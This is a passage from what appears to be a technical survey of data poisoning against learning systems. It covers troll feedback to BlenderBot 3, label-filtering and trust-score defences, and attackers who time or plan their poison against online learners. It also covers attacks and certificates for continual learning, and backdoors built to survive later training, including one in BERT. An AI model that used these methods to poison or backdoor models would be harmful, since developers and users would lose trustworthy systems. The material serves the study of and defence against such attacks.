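- Master trolls reversed labels at the same rate but sent the hard messages.
- Lazy trolls assigned many of their labels at random.
- Safe trolls marked everything as safe, and unsafe trolls marked everything as unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls sent only hard, unsafe messages and marked all of them as safe.

After training, the classifier was tested on 1,000 new messages, 900 safe and 100 unsafe. The error rate gives the two classes equal weight, so a classifier that called every message safe would have an error rate of 50% rather than 10%.

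The classifier's error rate was 4% when all the users were helpers and 31% when half were standard trolls. About 40% of the training labels were wrong in the second case, because the trolls reversed four labels in five. This attack was far heavier than the one that ruined SpamBayes, in which spam made up 1% of the training messages. SafetyMix is a reasonable model of a website overrun by trolls, but a poor model of a single careful attacker among thousands of honest users.

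### Judging the message, the user or both

The filters in the study all use cross-validation to find labels that seem wrong, because they have no trusted labels to compare them with. The defender splits the training data into several parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and has it predict the labels in the remaining part. The defender repeats this for every part, then compares the prediction for each message with the user's label. Trolls' labels are also used to train these models, so the method relies on the correct labels being common or consistent enough to outweigh the false ones.

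The simplest filter drops every message whose label disagrees with the prediction. Against standard trolls, this cut the error rate from 31% to 19%.

A filter can also drop everything a user sent if the predictions disagree with more than a set share of that user's labels. Used alone, this method had an error rate of 23%, worse than filtering individual messages. Ju and colleagues thought it too severe because even a troll labels some messages correctly. The filter discards those too, which matters in a training set of 200 messages.

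Combining the two methods worked best. Dropping the worst users entirely, then dropping the disputed messages from everyone else, cut the error rate to 12%. Removing exactly the mislabeled messages, which was possible only because the researchers knew which labels were false, cut it to 8%. That is still double the rate with only helpers, because removing bad examples leaves fewer to learn from.

The combined filter found 83% of the bad examples, but 46% of what it removed was good data. When there were no trolls, it raised the error rate from 4% to 5%, so losing good data did little harm on an easy task. It might do more harm where honest users disagree for good reasons, because this kind of filter treats an unusual opinion like a false label.

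### A trust score that uses the whole record

Ju and colleagues also tested a filter that still decides message by message but takes the sender's other messages into account. It gives each message a trust score:

score = αf(x) + (1 − α)g(other examples by the same user)

Here f(x) is the probability that the cross-validation model gives to the label the user chose. If a user marks a message as safe and the model gives a 40% chance that it is unsafe, then f(x) is 0.6. The second term, g, is the average of f over everything else the user sent. The weight α ranges from 0, where the score depends only on g, to 1, where it depends only on f(x). The filter drops any message whose score is below a cut-off.

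When the model's score for a message, f, is close to the cut-off, the sender's record can decide whether the filter keeps it. Suppose that α and the cut-off are both 0.5, and two people each send a message with an f of 0.6. The first person's other messages average 0.9, so the new one scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75 and the filter keeps it. The second person's other messages average 0.3, so the new one scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 and the filter drops it.

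This helps when trolls misbehave most of the time, but it also lets through more bad messages from users with a good record. Suppose a user sends eight honest messages with an f of 0.9 and two poisoned ones with an f of 0.2. For each poisoned message, the user's other nine average about 0.82, so it scores 0.51 and stays in the training set. A filter that judged each message alone would have dropped it. With three poisoned messages out of ten, the score falls to 0.47 and the filter drops all three. At these settings, an attacker can poison a fifth of their messages as long as the rest are convincing, and can repeat this on as many accounts as they have.

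Ju and colleagues did not test this strategy directly. The safe troll is the closest case they tested, because its labels are correct whenever the message is harmless. The trust score found only 6% of the bad examples in the safe troll test, while the combined filter found 96%. So a filter that uses the whole record can still catch this behaviour, though 60% of what the combined filter removed in that test was good data.

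The table gives the classifier's error rate, in per cent, for each kind of troll.

| Defence | Standard | Master | Lazy | Safe | Unsafe | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 29 | 16 | 21 | 22 | 21 |
| Drop disputed messages | 19 | 18 | 8 | 20 | 21 | 31 |
| Drop suspect users | 23 | 23 | 13 | 20 | 21 | 38 |
| Drop suspect users and disputed messages | 12 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 28 |
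| Trust score | 15 | 14 | 9 | 17 | 21 | 30 |
| Perfect removal | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

### Subtle abuse that nobody labels correctly

All the filters in the table increased the classifier's error rate against gaslight trolls. The rate was 21% with no defence, between 28% and 38% with the three filters that used the sender's record, and 31% when disputed messages were dropped. A perfect filter would have lowered it to 5%, so the honest half of the data was good enough to learn from, but these filters could not identify it.

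Ju and colleagues suggested that part of the problem was the lack of correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse. The helpers in the benchmark send ordinary messages, and only the trolls submit subtle abuse, which they always mark as safe. A model trained on this data is likely to predict that subtle abuse is safe. Its predictions then mostly match the trolls' labels and start to conflict with those of helpers who marked ordinary abuse as unsafe. The filter that assessed messages one by one found 12% of the trolls' messages, and 71% of the messages it removed came from helpers.

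That does not explain why the filter that dropped whole users produced the highest error rate of all, even though it removed only trolls in this test and caught 63% of their messages. The study contains no explanation for this. Odd results like this are perhaps not surprising with 200 training messages, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

For deliberate poisoning, the failure matters more than the successes. An attacker who wants a safety filter to allow a certain kind of abuse would behave much like a gaslight troll, sending examples of that abuse marked as acceptable and leaving everything else alone. RONI, the spam-filter defence, was similarly weak against attacks that targeted a single email.

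### The test on real conversations

Ju and colleagues then tested the idea on people who had talked to BlenderBot 3. They took 527 messages from 81 conversations and had three crowdworkers judge whether each was a good response, with the majority deciding. They compared two ways of finding the bad messages. The first used the score that an existing safety classifier gave to the message alone. The second used the trust-score formula to combine this score with the average for the same user's other messages. For several values of α, the second method raised fewer false alarms than the first while finding the same share of bad messages.

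This supports the approach's assumption that people who misbehave once tend to do it again. It is weaker evidence about poisoning. The users in this test had not labelled anything, so the researchers were detecting rude or useless messages, not false feedback. A polite user who systematically approved bad answers would have looked like a helper. The researchers also did not retrain a model on the remaining data.

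Ju and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The data are in English, the deployed chatbot served only the United States, and trolls elsewhere may behave differently, as the contrast between Tay and XiaoIce suggests. The study covers only two-way labels, and trolls might exploit written corrections or rankings in other ways. It also covers only one round of training, so it does not show whether a model that learns repeatedly from its users would compound its errors or correct them. The trolls in the study are also static attackers, since they follow fixed rules.

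### What Meta did with the conversations

Meta used the collected conversations to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x, which Xu and colleagues describe. The main experiments used more than 227,000 conversations from August to November 2022. The researchers counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages. By that rough measure, about 30% of users were hostile.

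Users who tried to provoke a chatbot sometimes still rated its replies fairly. Crowdworkers agreed with 91.7% of the thumbs-up ratings that users gave in ordinary conversations and 80.9% of those given in adversarial ones. A filter that discards all feedback from hostile users will therefore lose honest ratings along with the false ones.

To learn from the ratings, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model, a program that predicts whether people would call a given reply good or bad. They used it to measure how much filtering by user helped on real feedback. The reward model was right 80.7% of the time when trained on 94,428 raw ratings from the public, and 82.0% of the time after they removed users who disagreed too often with the cross-validation predictions. It reached 88.8% when trained instead on 22,928 labels from paid crowdworkers whose work Meta had checked, and 89.2% when trained on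 both sources. Using the paid labels instead of the public's raw ratings therefore improved accuracy about six times as much as filtering those ratings did, with about a quarter as many labels. The comparison somewhat favours the paid labels, because other crowdworkers had labelled the test examples.

Adding the public's ratings made the reward model slightly worse at telling safe replies from unsafe ones. The model trained on paid labels was correct 90.4% of the time. Adding the filtered public ratings lowered its accuracy to 87.6%. Adding datasets built specifically for safety raised it to more than 98%.

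The researchers used the conversations to train a smaller chatbot, with 3 billion weights, in several ways. When they trained it to imitate everything users had written, the share of its replies that the reward model rated as good fell from 83.3% to 79.0%. When they instead used the reward model to pick out good and bad replies from the chatbot's side of the conversations, and preference-tuned the chatbot on those, the share rose to 90.4%. This gain is partly circular because the reward model both selected the training examples and scored the result, but a second measure, based on answers written by experts, also improved.

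Even this method did not make the chatbot safer in the most hostile conversations, where 59.8% of its replies were safe after training, compared with 64.2% before. Xu and colleagues suspected that some unsafe replies had slipped into the approved set. The researchers succeeded when they rewrote the ending of each hostile conversation as a polite attempt to change the subject and trained the chatbot on the results. They also trained it not to give that answer in harmless conversations. The share of safe replies rose to 99.6%. The trolls' messages were useful because they showed where the chatbot failed, and they did little damage because Meta, not the trolls, chose the right answers.

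For the full-sized BlenderBot 3x, the researchers also discarded approved replies from any conversation in which the user had written unsafe text or drawn it from the chatbot. In tests on conversations whose earlier messages were safe, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its replies as good and 0.4% as inappropriate, compared with 85.3% and 1.3% for BlenderBot 3. Members of the public who tried both versions gave a thumbs up to 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's replies and 2.12% of BlenderBot 3's.

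Meta improved a chatbot using data from a public that included many trolls. It had months to prepare the data, thousands of paid labels to check it against, and no known opponent trying to plant a particular behaviour. Later experiments on poisoned ratings of language models studied attackers with that aim.

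## 2018 to 2026: the mathematics of an attacker who watches the model learn

The simulated trolls in Meta's experiments followed fixed rules. Most theoretical work on poisoning before 2018 also assumed a static attacker. Kloft and Laskov analysed a dynamic attacker in 2012, but only for one simple detector. Since 2018, researchers have studied how much an attacker gains by watching a model change, and whether the damage has a provable limit.

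### What a steady share of bad data does

One of the simplest models that keeps learning is a running average. After each data point z(t), it updates its estimate θ(t) by the rule

θ(t+1) = (1 − η)θ(t) + ηz(t)

The learning rate η, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one point moves the estimate. Suppose that a share ε of the points comes from an attacker who always sends the value a, and that the honest points average μ. The average incoming point is then (1 − ε)μ + εa, and the estimate settles around that value instead of μ. In the long run, the attack shifts it by an average of

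ε(a − μ)

If the attacker controls 1% of the points and sends 10 while honest points average 0, the shift is 0.1. The learning rate does not appear in the formula. It affects only how quickly the shift arrives, because after t points the average shift is

ε(a − μ)[1 − (1 − η)ᵗ]

With η at 0.1, half of the shift arrives after about 7 points. With η at 0.01 it takes 69 points, and with η at 0.001 it takes 693. Slower learning therefore delays the damage but doesn't reduce it if the attack continues. A low learning rate does limit the damage from a brief attack. A single point with value 10 moves an estimate from 0 to 1 when η is 0.1, but only to 0.01 when η is 0.001.

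To reduce the lasting shift, the developer has to reduce ε or a. Controlling who may contribute lowers ε, and screening the content of each contribution limits a. The two effects multiply, so if μ is 0, cutting both ε and a to a tenth reduces the shift from 0.1 to 0.001.

A shift of this size can also be hard to notice. If the honest points have a standard deviation of 1 and η is 0.01, the estimate is typically off by about 0.07 even without an attack.

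### Choosing when to send the poison

In a running average, a point that arrived k steps ago has a weight of η(1 − η)ᵏ, so recent points count most. An attacker with a limited number of bad points can so gain by choosing when to send them. Wang and Chaudhuri studied this for linear classifiers in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018). A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class by the sign of the total. The classifiers in the study adjusted their weights slightly after each example to reduce their error.

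The attacker knew the whole stream of 400 examples beforehand and could alter a limited number of them. The attacker's plan took account of the order in which the model would learn from the examples, but this was not yet a dynamic attacker, because nothing that happened during training could change the plan.

The best timing depended on the attacker's goal and the learning rate. When the learning rate stayed constant or fell slowly, attacks meant to ruin the final model altered examples near the end of the stream, while attacks meant to cause errors throughout the stream mostly altered early ones. When the learning rate fell quickly, in proportion to 1/t, both kinds of attack concentrated on the beginning, because the largest updates happen then and later ones are too small to undo them.

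These attacks were highly effective on all but the simplest of four data sets. They did more harm than flipping labels or placing poison from an older method at random positions. Models whose learning rate fell quickly were the most vulnerable. A fast drop in the learning rate gives the earliest contributors lasting influence, so their data need the most careful checks. Wang and Chaudhuri suggested, but did not test, averaging many recent versions of the classifier so that the result does not depend heavily on a few examples.

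### Planning several steps ahead

An attacker in practice can't see future data. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, took that knowledge away and treated the attack as a control problem, the kind of mathematics that engineers use to steer machines. At each step the attacker sees the current model and the next honest data point, and may replace that point with an altered one. The cost of the step is

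cost = k × (distance of the model from the attacker's goal) + (size of the alteration)

where k sets how much the attacker cares about the goal compared with the alterations. The attacker tries to minimise the total cost over time, with later costs counting slightly less.

A greedy attacker optimises only the current step. A planning attacker uses the data seen so far to guess what future data will look like, and works out the best series of alterations for the next several steps. It then makes only the first alteration, observes the result and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

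Zhang and colleagues tested both attackers on a program that tracked the centres of two groups of numbers. The true centres were −1 and +1, and the program's estimates started at −2 and +2. Honest data would have drawn the estimates inwards, but the attacker wanted to push them out to −3 and +3. Over 500 data points, the attacker's total score, where lower is better for the attacker, was 3,643 with no attack, 3,372 for the greedy attacker and 1,265 for the planner. An attacker who knew all the future data scored 1,256, so not knowing the future worsened the planner's score by less than 1%.

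The greedy attacker did badly because the penalty for a large alteration exceeds its benefit in the current step. The planner accepted large penalties at the beginning to move the model quickly, and then needed only small alterations to hold it in place. The results were similar on ten real data sets. The planner matched the all-knowing attacker on all seven sets where it looked 80 steps ahead, while the greedy attacker never did much better than no attack.

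The researchers also proved that the planner's disadvantage shrinks as it observes more data. If the honest data come from a fixed finite set, the upper bound on this disadvantage is proportional to 1/√n after n observations. The bound has a large constant, so the experiments are better evidence of how little the attacker loses.

This attacker had far more power than a user of a public service, because they could read the model exactly and alter every point in the data stream. The computation was also heavy, with up to 24 hours allowed for 300 attack steps on models with at most 30 features per example. The result is still useful to a defender because it suggests that keeping future data secret is a weak defence when the attacker can learn what typical data look like.

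Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, showed that an attacker can also prepare damage without visible harm at first. During a long first phase, the poisoned data leave the model's accuracy almost unchanged but make the model unusually sensitive to one specific batch. A single update on that batch then sharply reduces accuracy.

The attack relies on the gradient, the direction in weight space in which an error rises fastest. For a small step, learning from a batch changes the error on clean data by approximately

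−η × (gradient of the clean error) · (gradient of the batch error)

The dot product of the gradients for clean data and for the batch is positive when they point in similar directions. In ordinary training they usually do, so learning from the batch also reduces the error on clean data. The preparation phase moves the weights to values where the gradients for clean data and for the final batch point in strongly opposed directions, while keeping the clean error low.

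A developer who tests accuracy after every update would see it drop after the last one and could reject that update. But the previous checkpoint, whose accuracy looks normal, already contains the attacker's preparation. Restoring it would leave the model just as sensitive to the same batch if the attacker sent it again.

### Filters that block a direction

A year after Wang and Chaudhuri's work on attacks, *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) examined filters that drop an example before the model learns from it. The paper assumed that the attacker knew exactly what the filter would accept.

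In the linear classifiers they studied, learning from an example with features x and label y (+1 or −1) moves the weights by a positive multiple of yx. The accepted examples therefore determine the directions in which the model can move. If the filter accepts examples of any length that point straight from the current weights to the attacker's target, the attacker can get there fast, because each additional digit of precision takes only a fixed number of extra examples. But if all the accepted examples lie in a convex region (one without dents or holes) that misses this direction, the attacker can never reach the target, however many examples they send. Unlike a limit on the poisoning rate, such a filter still works when the attacker supplies most of the data.

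A limit on the length of x slows the attacker down without blocking any direction, but it rejects honest examples if the developer sets it too low. A filter can instead reject examples too far from the average of their own class. The "Slab" filter measures that distance only along the line between the averages of the two classes. For both distance filters, the researchers assumed that the developer had calculated the averages from clean data that the attacker could not alter.

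They also analysed a defence in which an independent person or program supplies the labels. Whether it stops the attacker depends on the target. Correctly labelled examples are enough to move the model all the way to some targets, but no number of them would move it all the way to others. This is consistent with the failure of correct labels to protect the worm detectors.

The experiments covered breast-cancer records with 9 features, film reviews with 100, and two sets of images with 784. In the first round, attackers added 80 to 200 poisoned examples at the end of the stream to reverse the classifier. Slab was the strongest of the three filters tested, and the length limit was the weakest. Slab could block the attacker while still accepting 70% to 80% of the honest examples.

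In a second round, attackers controlled 10% of the stream but could not choose which positions, and they did not know the future data. The harm depended heavily on how hard the task was to learn from honest data. Attackers caused the fewest errors on the cancer records and the most on the film reviews, where weak filters let them cause more errors than they had sent examples.

Wang and colleagues constructed two cases that explain the difference. In the first, a single feature decides the label, so every honest example gives the classifier all the information it needs. An attacker who adds one poisoned example for every ten honest ones cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the honest examples. In the second, there are 10,000 features, and each honest example gives the classifier information about only one of them. The same attacker can, with a probability above 99%, cause errors on at least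 half of the first million honest examples. Unusual requests to a language model are presumably closer to the second case, since few honest users send data that would correct the model's mistakes on such requests.

The filters worked best when they accepted most of the stream, usually 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Stricter settings removed too much of the clean data that would have repaired the damage. Slab's success may also depend on the attackers' goal of reversing the whole classifier, which requires moving the model along the line that Slab measures. An attacker who wanted to change the answer to one input might not need to do that. The researchers left targeted attacks and backdoors to later work.

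### A limit that holds for every strategy

A defence that survives several attacks may still fail against a better one. A certificate avoids this problem by covering all attacks within stated bounds. Before 2025, certificates for poisoning dealt with static attackers, but Bose and colleagues then developed a general method for dynamic attackers.

In this analysis, the model's current weights, θ, are the state of a Markov process, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. With probability ε, the next data point comes from the attacker, who may choose anything that the developer's content checks allow. Otherwise it comes from honest users. The attacker sees the weights and picks the point that will do the most harm in the long run, where ℓ(θ) measures the harm done by having weights θ. Nobody can test every possible strategy, so the method finds a limit on the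 harm that any of them could do.

To do this, the defender chooses a function h(θ) that assigns a number to each possible set of weights. For every θ and every poisoned point that the attacker could send, the defender then considers the quantity

E[h(θ′)] − h(θ) + ℓ(θ)

where θ′ stands for the weights after the next update and E for the average over chance. The largest value that this quantity can take is the certificate, and no strategy can make the long-run average harm exceed it. To see why, add the quantity up over many updates. Each h(θ′) cancels against the −h(θ) of the following step, so only the first and last values of h remain. Divided by a large number of steps, they contribute almost nothing, and what is left is the average of ℓ.

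Any suitable h gives a valid limit, but a poor choice gives one too high to be useful, so the defender looks for the h that gives the lowest limit. Bose and colleagues derived the method from duality, a principle in optimisation that turns the attacker's search for the greatest harm into the defender's search for the lowest limit. Under some technical conditions, the two searches give the same number.

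For example, suppose the model is the running average, η is 0.01, and honest points have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker controls 1% of the points and can send any value from −10 to 10. With squared error ℓ(θ) = θ², choosing h(θ) = 72.5θ² gives a certificate of about 0.026. The average squared error is 0.005 with no attack and 0.020 if the attacker always sends 10.

So an attacker who watches this model could do at most about 30% more harm, in squared error, than one who keeps sending the same value. Watching helps a little because the attacker can push the estimate further in the direction it has already drifted, but the limits on ε and a matter far more. Planning gave the attacker a large advantage in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, but in a different setting, where the attacker could alter every point and was penalized for each alteration.

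### Paying for robustness with accuracy

Bose and colleagues also used the certificate to choose a model's settings, such as its learning rate and the strength of its regularisation. They looked for the settings that minimise

ordinary error + κ × certificate

where κ sets how much the developer cares about attacks. The certificate depends on what honest data look like, and a developer doesn't know that about future data. The researchers therefore tuned the settings on related data sets and assumed that the new data would be similar enough.

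Regularising the running average can make it more robust to attack but less accurate on honest data. Suppose a penalty of strength s pulls the estimate towards 0, which in the long run divides it by 1 + s. If honest points average 1 and the attacker sends 10 in 1% of cases, the attack shifts the unpenalised estimate by 0.09. A penalty of 0.1 reduces that shift to 0.082, but it also reduces the estimate from honest data alone from 1 to 0.91, so it adds more error than it removes. A linear classifier can lose less accuracy, because shrinking all its weights equally doesn't change which class it chooses.

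In the image experiments, the researchers used a pretrained network to turn each picture into 30 features and trained a linear classifier on them. Between 1% and 5% of the data came from the attacker. For handwritten digits, they tuned the settings on pairs such as 4 and 9, then tested the classifier on telling 1 from 7. They tried two gradient-based attacks and one label-flipping attack, and all three did less harm than the certificate's upper bound. This is consistent with the proof, but a stronger attack could do more harm than these three.

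They ran a similar test on a linear model that predicted helpfulness and correctness ratings for chatbot answers, which is closer to learning from user feedback. Both the certificates and the attacks showed that badly chosen settings left this model vulnerable.

When estimating an average in 20 dimensions, the researchers added random noise to each update and reported a much lower error under attack than with no defence. This is hard to reconcile with the mathematics, because independent noise in a running average makes the estimate more scattered and can only raise the squared error that the best possible attacker can cause. The results for classifiers are easier to interpret.

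The certificates cover only linear classifiers and the estimation of averages. The general formula applies to any model that learns one step at a time, but using it requires finding the largest value of a quantity over all possible weights, and nobody has a practical way to do that for a network with billions of weights. Other certificates are based on when the poisoned data arrived instead of how much of it there is.

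### When poison looks like real change

The limit for the running average, like Kloft and Laskov's, assumes that the average of honest data doesn't change. But a model that must follow real changes may also follow an attacker's false ones. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) try to determine which attacks a developer can still defend against.

In their setting, data arrive as a sequence of T tasks, each with its own training set. After each task the developer updates the weights under a regularisation penalty. The attacker knows the current model and the new data set. Hu and Duan classify attacks by three properties:

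- Frequency. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if it stays below a fixed number however long training goes on.
- Size. An attack is unbounded if the average squared size of the changes to a poisoned task can grow at least in proportion to T, and bounded if it grows more slowly or not at all.
- Shift. An attack is shifted if the changes push the data in some direction on average, and non-shifted if they average out to zero and so act like extra noise.

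They judge a defence by whether the model's excess error is certain to approach zero as the number of tasks grows.

| Frequency | Size | Shift | Result for regularisation-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee possible for some problems |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee possible for some problems |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Guarantee with a check between tasks |
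| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Guarantee, with faster learning under an adapted penalty |

The proof of the negative result uses a problem with a single unknown number, w\*. Each task supplies one noisy measurement of it, and the model updates by

w(t) = c(t)w(t−1) + [1 − c(t)] × (measurement)

where c(t) is closer to 1 when the penalty is stronger. This is the running average again, except that the developer can choose a different learning rate for every task. The attacker adds the same amount Δ to each measurement. If the developer's choices let the influence of the starting value fade away completely, the average estimate approaches w\* + Δ. If they don't, some of the model's initial error stays for ever, even when nobody attacks. No series of penalties avoids both problems.

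The poisoned measurements look exactly like honest measurements would if the right answer were w\* + Δ. A penalty strong enough to stop the model from following the poison would also stop it from following a real change of that kind.

The theorem applies to attacks on a fixed proportion of tasks, but in the proof the attacker poisons every task, and nobody would expect a model to find the truth when all its data are wrong by the same amount. The running average better indicates the harm from poisoning a smaller share. If the attacker poisons a random share ε of the tasks and the developer sets the penalties without looking at the data, the lasting shift is εΔ. A developer who inspects the data might do better as long as most tasks are honest. The theorem also covers only methods based on regularisation, and does not address who should be allowed to supply a task.

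Noise that averages to zero can also prevent convergence if it is large enough. Averaging over T tasks divides the variance of the noise by at most T. If the variance of the attacker's noise grows as fast as T, longer training never removes its effect.

### Checking each task against the one before

When only a few tasks are poisoned, the obvious defence is to reject any task that moves the model unusually far. But if an attack gets through, the next clean task may also move the model far because it corrects the damage, and the developer would then reject the correction.

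Hu and Duan solve this with a score that combines the last two updates so that the influence of all earlier ones cancels out. In the problem with a single unknown number, the score is the difference between the two latest measurements, regardless of the model's earlier state. A high score means that at least one of the two tasks is suspicious. Because the developer cannot tell which, the method discards both and restores the model from before them. A single poisoned task therefore usually causes an honest one to be discarded too.

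The defence needs poisoned tasks to be rare because, if an attacker shifts many neighbouring tasks by the same amount, these tasks agree with each other and the score rises only where the run begins or ends. An attacker who increases the shift gradually, as in the "Boiling Frog" attack on network monitors, would also have to poison many tasks, more than the guarantee covers.

For linear regression, Hu and Duan proved that the extra error from K poisoned tasks is at most proportional to K²/T, where T is the total number of tasks. Doubling the number of poisoned tasks therefore requires four times as many tasks overall to keep the same limit. The proof assumes that the attacker changes only the labels and that every task has the same correct answer. If the correct answer changed over time, honest tasks would sometimes produce high scores too, and the developer would discard data that the model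 needed.

The researchers tested the method on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each divided into 100 tasks of 500 pictures. They poisoned 10 of the tasks. For CIFAR-10 they trained a small network from scratch, and for CIFAR-100 they trained only the last layer of a pretrained network. The method found every poisoned task in both experiments. On CIFAR-100 its accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model, while ordinary regularisation and a replay method learned more slowly.

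Accuracy alone would have been a poor warning sign on CIFAR-100, because it stayed fairly stable under attack while the score rose sharply. But the attack was crude. It added 10 to each of the 768 features in every poisoned example and was not designed to keep the score low. An attacker who knew about the check would presumably choose something harder to detect.

### Limiting the harm from constant noise

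If the attacker adds noise to every task, discarding suspicious tasks would leave nothing to learn from. The model can still converge if the noise is bounded and averages to zero, but an attacker can slow it down by putting the noise where the model is most sensitive, usually in a direction that the honest data contain little information about. With a standard penalty, one such direction can determine how much harm the attack does.

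Hu and Duan adapt the penalty to each direction. They strengthen it where the model would otherwise react too much, until the attacker gains the same amount from noise in any of the most exposed directions. The model then learns somewhat more slowly in those directions, even when nobody has tampered with the data. Hu and Duan treat the choice of penalty as a game in which the developer minimises the error under the worst noise the attacker could add.

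In the special case where the set of exposed directions stays the same, the new penalty lowers the limit on the error at every stage, but the limit still falls in proportion to 1/T, as it does with the standard penalty. In a simulation with 8 features and 10 tasks, the error fell faster with the new penalty. On CIFAR-100, with noise in every task, the new penalty also reduced the loss of accuracy.

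The replay method in these experiments kept five old pictures per category for CIFAR-100. It did better than ordinary regularisation when only 10 tasks were poisoned, because the clean old pictures counteracted the poisoning. When every task contained noise, it did much worse than the methods with a penalty, because it didn't limit how far the model could move in its most sensitive directions.

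## 2020 to 2026: attacks on methods meant to preserve old knowledge

In 2020, researchers began to attack regularisation and replay, the usual protections against forgetting. They mostly tested their attacks on small image classifiers that learn a series of tasks, such as telling 0 from 1 and then 2 from 3. Once such a model starts a new task, it is no longer trained on data from earlier tasks unless a replay store supplies it.

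### False memories

Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, attacked elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a widely used form of regularisation. EWC protects the weights that most strongly affect the error on each task's training data. If those data contain a backdoor, the weights that link the trigger to the false label can also count as important, and EWC would then preserve the backdoor along with what the model learned correctly.

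The researchers tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The model learned five tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. The attacker couldn't see the model, but could add a small grey square to 1% of the training images and label them "0". The attacker targeted the first task, which the model had learned from clean data.

After the attacker had poisoned all four later tasks, the model still classified 98.0% of ordinary first-task images correctly. When half of the test images carried the square, accuracy fell to 68.6%, which implies about 39% on the images with the square. Poisoning only the last task had much less effect, leaving accuracy on those images at about 85%. The attack had planted a backdoor that worked even on the first task, whose training data the attacker never touched. Umer and colleagues called this forgetting, but the model could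 still classify ordinary first-task images.

*False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022) extended the attack to colour photographs, models that replay artificially generated examples, and triggers that people cannot see. Every version of the 2020 experiments poisoned the final task and tested the model straight afterwards, so none measured whether EWC would preserve the backdoor through later clean updates.

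### Backdoors that survive clean updates

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three ordinary backdoors in the first of five tasks made from the CIFAR-10 photographs and kept the later tasks clean. The model used Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which trains it to give the same answers on new images as its previous version. The backdoors worked at first and then weakened, with success rates averaging 73% to 75% over the five tasks. LwF evidently did not protect them well, possibly because none of the new images contain the trigger, so LwF does not train the model to keep its response to it. EWC protects weights directly and might preserve the backdoors better.

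Guo and colleagues then designed a backdoor to survive training on later tasks. They had noticed that a few neurons, the small computing units of a network, hardly change after the task that relies on them. In one test, the weights of 200 such neurons changed by an average of 0.05 over later tasks, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen ones. The attack builds the trigger's effect into these stable neurons. It succeeded about 90% of the time on average, under both regularisation and replay, while the same attack on random neurons failed from the second task onwards.

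The attack also worked on BERT, a language model, which sorted newsgroup posts by topic. A baseball player's name in a hockey post made the model classify it as baseball. The average success rate was 93.4% across ten tasks, and 85% at the end. But the attacker has to control how the model trains on one task and adjust its weights directly, which a dishonest model supplier could do but an ordinary user could not.

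### Poison that causes forgetting

Other attackers want the model to lose an old skill entirely, without any trigger. The obvious method is to slip mislabelled examples of the old task into the new data. Liu and Ditzler (2023) did this in the last two of five tasks in *PACOL*. Their model used generative replay, in which a second network produces imitations of old examples. On handwritten digits, 1% poison reduced accuracy on the first task from 87.1% to 22.9%, and 5% reduced it to 4.3%. Since 4.3% is worse than guessing, the model had learned the attacker's labels as well as losing the right ones.

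A filter can catch such examples because they look out of place. PACOL therefore starts with images from the new task, keeps their correct labels, and alters the pixels slightly. It chooses each altered image x′ to minimise

distance[∇L(x′, correct label), ∇L(old image, false label)]

where ∇L is the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. If the two gradients match, training on the harmless-looking image changes the model in the same way as training on the mislabelled one.

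The disguise weakened the attack. At 5% poison, first-task accuracy fell to 65.7% when the attacker could read the model's weights, and to 63.7% when the attacker knew neither the weights nor the architecture and used a substitute model trained on similar data. One outlier filter caught 98.5% of the mislabelled images at its highest setting, but only 7.8% of PACOL's. PACOL had little effect on CIFAR-10 photographs, though, where 5% poison lowered first-task accuracy from 78.3% to 75.6%, even with access to the weights.

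*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) removed the attacker's need for old data. The attacker has the model's weights and all the data for the next task, but doesn't know which regularisation method the developer uses. The attacker first searches for images that the model confidently assigns to its old classes, and uses them as rough reconstructions of the old training data. The attacker then finds small changes to the new images that make the model do worse on the reconstructions after it trains on the changed images. In one test, the attack worked about as well with the reconstructions as with real old images.

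On CIFAR-100, the researchers divided the data into ten tasks and poisoned every image in the last one. Without an attack, an EWC model lost an average of 5.2 percentage points of accuracy on earlier tasks by the end of training. The attack increased this drop to 12.6 points when it could change each pixel by up to 10% of the brightness range, and to 29.1 points when the limit was 30%. Random noise at the 30% level caused a drop of 12.2 points, so the attack's careful design accounted for much of the damage.

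A developer might have noticed the stronger attack, because it also cut accuracy on the newest task from 68.3% to 25.5%. A "cautious" version that tried to preserve that accuracy still cut it to 42.2%. A stronger penalty reduced the forgetting only slightly and made the model worse overall. Hu and Duan later proved that no choice of penalty gives a guarantee when attacks of some kinds are frequent.

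### Poisoned replay

A replay store can keep a poisoned example in training long after the attacker has left. If a service keeps 500 old examples, 1% of them poisoned, and replays 50 at random in each training step, the model will train on a poisoned example about once every two steps. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which someone with write access changes the label of every stored example and the detector trains on those labels in all later updates.

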